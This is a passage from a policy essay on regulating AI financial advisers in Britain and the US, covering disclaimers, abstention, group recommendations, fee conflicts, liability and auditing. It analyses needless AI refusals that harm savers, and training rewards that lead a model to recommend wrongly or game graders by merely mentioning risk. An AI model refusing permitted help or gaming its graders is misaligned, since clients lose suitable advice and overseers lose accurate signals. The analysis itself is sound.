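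Britain's FCA draws the boundary elsewhere. It holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within it (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) argues that its view of general-purpose chatbots deserves serious scrutiny.

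For now the FCA is relying partly on warnings. In October 2026 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on AI-generated financial advice (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). Such disclaimers address a real misunderstanding. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* found that 44 percent of young investors surveyed wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and about a third expected compensation if the advice went wrong.

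The woman with the roof repair can learn from a disclaimer that nobody will compensate her, but the disclaimer does not make the annuity suitable. Under the Westpac ruling, it does not necessarily change what kind of advice she has received either. In the FCA's survey, 73 percent of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38 percent thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its output.

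A developer can avoid the argument about labels by having the model follow the full procedure for declining whenever a user might reasonably think an answer is tailored to her. Following it whenever she mentions a personal fact would make simple questions tedious.

Some recommendations emerge only over several messages. A user might read in a model's first message that bonds pay more than savings accounts, in the next that a certain company has never missed a payment, and in a third that its bonds are still on sale. Each message only gives information, but together they suggest buying the bonds. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports a similar concern from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice. An auditor should therefore judge the whole conversation.

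### When doing nothing does harm

Abstention is easiest to defend when it leaves the client in a safe position. In investing, the adviser can usually identify one, such as keeping money in a savings account or an existing pension, but staying there may still cost the client money. If £20,000 earns 1 percent a year while prices rise by 3 percent, after ten years it will buy only what about £16,400 buys today. A client with high-interest debt can lose much more by leaving her cash in the bank instead of repaying the debt.

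*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA's study of how AI could change retail finance, estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If all of it could earn two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year. The realistic gain is smaller because some of those savers will need their money next month. The review also found that only 30 percent of consumers have life insurance or cover for lost income. If a parent has neither, doing nothing leaves the family unprotected should that parent die or lose their income.

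An adviser who declines to recommend a product can still tell the client what her present position costs her. The procedure for declining also takes a bad status quo into account, because it compares each product with what the client has now. A low-cost fund that barely beats a good savings account may easily beat an account that pays no interest. A rule that assumed the client loses nothing by staying where she is would be wrong.

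Agents raise a harder problem because they can reach a point where stopping is worse than either finishing or never starting. This happened to the agents that cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing a problem with the new booking. Suppose an agent is moving a client's £50,000 from one fund to another. It sells the first fund on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the second has closed to new investors. If the first fund has risen 3 percent overnight, restoring the client's original holding costs £1,500 more than the sale brought in.

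European law partly addresses this by requiring a firm to collect information on both investments before it recommends a switch. An agent should do the same, treat the sale and the purchase as one decision, and complete every check before the first irreversible step. Some problems will still appear partway through, so the developer should also decide where the money goes if the purchase fails and make sure the client hears about the failure the same day.

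It is unclear what abstaining means for an agent that manages money continuously. Mills describes five roles for a person working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Securities advice fits the consultant role, in which the AI recommends and the person decides. When the person is an observer, the AI acts within agreed limits and the person only monitors the results.

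Suppose such an agent keeps 60 percent of a portfolio in shares and stops trading because it is unsure of the client's plans. If the shares then rise by half and the rest of the portfolio holds its value, shares will make up 69 percent of the total. The client now has more risk than she agreed to, although the agent did nothing. Portfolio managers face the same difficulty, but they can telephone the client. An agent's developer might define abstention as buying nothing new while still making trades that bring the risk back within the client's limits.

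### Refusals that nobody complains about

In the cases from Hanly to Reynolds, regulators penalised advisers for what they recommended, not for declining to recommend anything. A steelworker who lost £80,000 after a bad transfer could show a regulator the loss, but a saver whom an adviser needlessly turned away has no loss on a statement and may never learn that a suitable product existed. A system for AI advisers modelled only on these cases would punish bad recommendations much more than needless refusals.

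When careful advice reaches few people, others may turn to general-purpose AI tools. In Britain, according to Mills, about 9 percent of consumers use traditional regulated advice, while around 26 percent trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Strict rules are only one possible reason for the gap, since many people have too little money for a personal adviser to be worth the fee.

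A regime called targeted support, which began in 2026, is meant to reach more of them. It lets authorised firms recommend something designed for a group of people with common characteristics, without producing a personal recommendation for each person. A firm might define a group of savers who have no expensive debts, have six months' expenses in reserve and will not need the rest of their cash for at least five years. It could then suggest a diversified fund to everyone in the group. The woman with the roof repair would be outside the group because of her nine-month deadline.

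Group recommendations are cheaper than full advice, but they miss individual details. Suppose 1,000 people have idle cash. Full advice reaches 90 of them and makes each £300 a year better off, for a total gain of £27,000. A group recommendation reaches 500. It suits 450, who gain £300 each, but the other 50 have an unusual circumstance and lose £1,000 each. The net gain is £85,000, more than three times as much.

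A developer who trains a model to maximise average benefit would choose the group recommendation. The suitability rule in ordinary securities advice would forbid an adviser to recommend the fund to any of the 50 whose profile showed the problem, however much the others gained. An AI adviser might avoid much of this conflict by asking each of the 500 people three more questions, at almost no extra cost. Mills suggests that, if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error, the FCA should reconsider whether firms can use it to give more individual support.

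Needless refusals also send clients elsewhere. The July survey that EconoTimes describes found that about 80 percent of less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. PYMNTS cites a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free account, when the limit was £20,000. In mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*, the trade body TISA warned of "unsuitable recommendations with no clear accountability, suitability assessment or route to redress". Trade bodies have an interest in seeing their members' rivals regulated, but the description is accurate for a chatbot outside the FCA's remit.

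Refused clients seldom complain, so a firm has to look for the harm itself, and it can use its separate sample of refusals to estimate the cost. If 60 of 400 refused clients could have had a suitable product worth £200 a year to each, the refusals in the sample cost those clients £12,000 a year. The firm can then compare that with what unsuitable recommendations cost the clients who received them. Rusu wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, but few people would describe an unnecessary refusal as either, so incident reports will not supply the figure for refusals.

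### What a fine cannot do to a model

Securities enforcement relies on advisers responding to money. Suppose a broker expects to earn $5,000 from unsuitable sales. If the SEC catches him, he must give up the $5,000 and pay a $12,500 penalty, the amount each of Western's brokers paid. On these figures, he profits on average unless his chance of being caught is above about 29 percent. A larger penalty or a ban would lower that threshold.

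A model earns no commission and pays no fine, so a penalty can improve its advice only if the penalised company changes the model's training, its instructions or the software around it. A model also cannot reliably report what shaped its advice. A human broker knows which product earns him more, but training can bias a model towards a product even if the model has no information about who profits.

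This undermines the comparison less than it might seem to, because neither Hanly nor Regulation Best Interest makes the duty depend on motive. The Westpac test depends on what the adviser said and how the client might reasonably have understood it, so it works equally well for a model.

Training can also give a model an incentive like a commission. Suppose the developer rewards replies that users rate as helpful, and users rate 80 percent of product recommendations as helpful but only 30 percent of refusals. The model will learn to recommend products even when it should refuse. Contingent charging put British pension advisers under similar pressure, and the remedy is similar too. The developer should reward a correct refusal as much as a correct recommendation.

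A developer has more power than a regulator to correct bad advice early. The SEC finds only some bad sales and punishes them years later, while a developer can grade every answer in training and correct the model before it advises any client. But graders make mistakes, and training reinforces the answers they wrongly reward. If they approve any recommendation that mentions risk, the model may learn to mention risk and still recommend an annuity when it should recommend nothing.

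The operator of an AI adviser can still have a motive to favour one product. Mills expects AI services to develop referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, any of which could create such a motive. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

An auditor can test for such a conflict by changing which fund pays the operator a fee. Suppose an adviser recommends fund A to 90 of 200 test clients when A pays. If it recommends A to only 60 of the same clients when fund B pays instead, the fee is probably influencing the advice. The test works if the payment information is in the model's instructions or in the software that ranks the funds. If the preference comes from training, swapping the fees will change nothing, and the auditor should compare the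 model with an earlier version.

### Who answers for a chatbot

If a penalty has to reach a company, somebody must decide which one. In Britain the answer depends on the activity, not the technology. The Treasury defines the activities that require authorisation, and a firm needs it only if it carries them out by way of business. On the FCA's current view, the position is roughly this:

| Source of the advice or trade | Who answers to the FCA |
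|---|---|
| A regulated firm that uses AI with its clients | The firm and its senior managers |
| A tool built specifically to give financial advice | Probably its provider, who would need authorisation |
| An agent that invests or arranges borrowing for users | Its provider, if it carries out a regulated activity |
| A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about money | Normally nobody |

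The first row applies even when another company supplies the model. The Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

The third row became clearer on November 24, 2026, when the FCA published its expectations for AI agents. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that technology companies cannot avoid needing authorisation just by calling themselves providers. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), some agents may need it at launch and others may need it later as they change. The regulator is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A company could therefore need a licence after a software update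 that lets its chatbot place trades instead of only discussing them.

The last row is the weak point. Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. He also recommended that it consider asking the government for stronger powers. But Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that in October the FCA's head of consumer investments said it would not advocate legislative change on AI. Consumer protection law may give a harmed user some redress, though Mills notes its effectiveness can depend on context.

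American rules leave a similar gap. FINRA reminded its member firms in 2024 that its rules apply when they use generative AI, and it penalised Robinhood for approvals that software had made. But FINRA has authority only over its members and the people who work for them. A chatbot company that is neither a broker nor a registered adviser may have to obey other laws, such as those against fraud, without having to check whether its advice is suitable for the user.

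A developer outside the regulators' reach could do some good by voluntarily adopting the duty to abstain. But users would have to trust the developer to enforce it, and they would still lack the right to compensation that clients of an authorised firm may have.

### One error, many clients

Suppose 1,000 human advisers each have 100 clients, and each adviser independently has a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding how a leveraged fund works. About 20 advisers will get it wrong, and about 2,000 clients will receive bad advice. Now suppose one model advises all 100,000 clients and also has a 2 percent chance of misunderstanding the fund. The average number of badly advised clients is still 2,000, but there is a 98 percent chance that no client receives bad advice and a 2 percent chance that all 100,000 do.

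Compensation is much harder to arrange in the second case. If each client lost £1,000, the firm would owe £100 million at once and might fail, as several firms did after British Steel. A second opinion may not help either. Mills warns that firms using similar models could make the same mistakes together, so a client who moves to another bank could receive the same bad recommendation.

A client can also keep pressing an AI adviser for a recommendation in ways that would embarrass her in front of a person. If the AI wrongly recommends the leveraged fund in 5 percent of conversations and each attempt is independent, a client who starts ten new conversations has about a 40 percent chance of getting the recommendation at least once. She may not mean to cheat, since people often repeat a question because they did not understand the first answer.

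Keeping a record of earlier attempts would limit this, as it would have with the options applicants. But if the client goes to another company, that company won't have the record, and most people would probably object if it did.

An auditor can also repeat a model's conversation with one fact changed, which securities regulators could never do with a human adviser. Nobody could ask Westpac's caller to forget member 1 and make the same call again to a member who mentioned her life insurance. The auditor can run the model's conversation 100 times as it happened and 100 times with that fact added. If the recommendation stays the same, the model is ignoring the insurance. The auditor does not have to depend on a few old files, as the tribunal did in Dunne's case.

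The same method can help after an error. Once a firm discovers that its adviser misunderstood the leveraged fund, it can correct the model, search its records for every client who received the advice and run their cases again. The British Steel reviews took years of work on individual files. A rerun would take much less time, although people would still have to contact the clients and calculate what the firm owed them.

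All of this depends on keeping the exact model that gave the advice, along with its instructions and the product information it used. Companies update their models often, so an auditor who tests this month's version may not find a fault that affected clients in the spring. A firm that rents its model from another company should therefore have a contract that guarantees access to old versions for at least as long as clients can bring claims.
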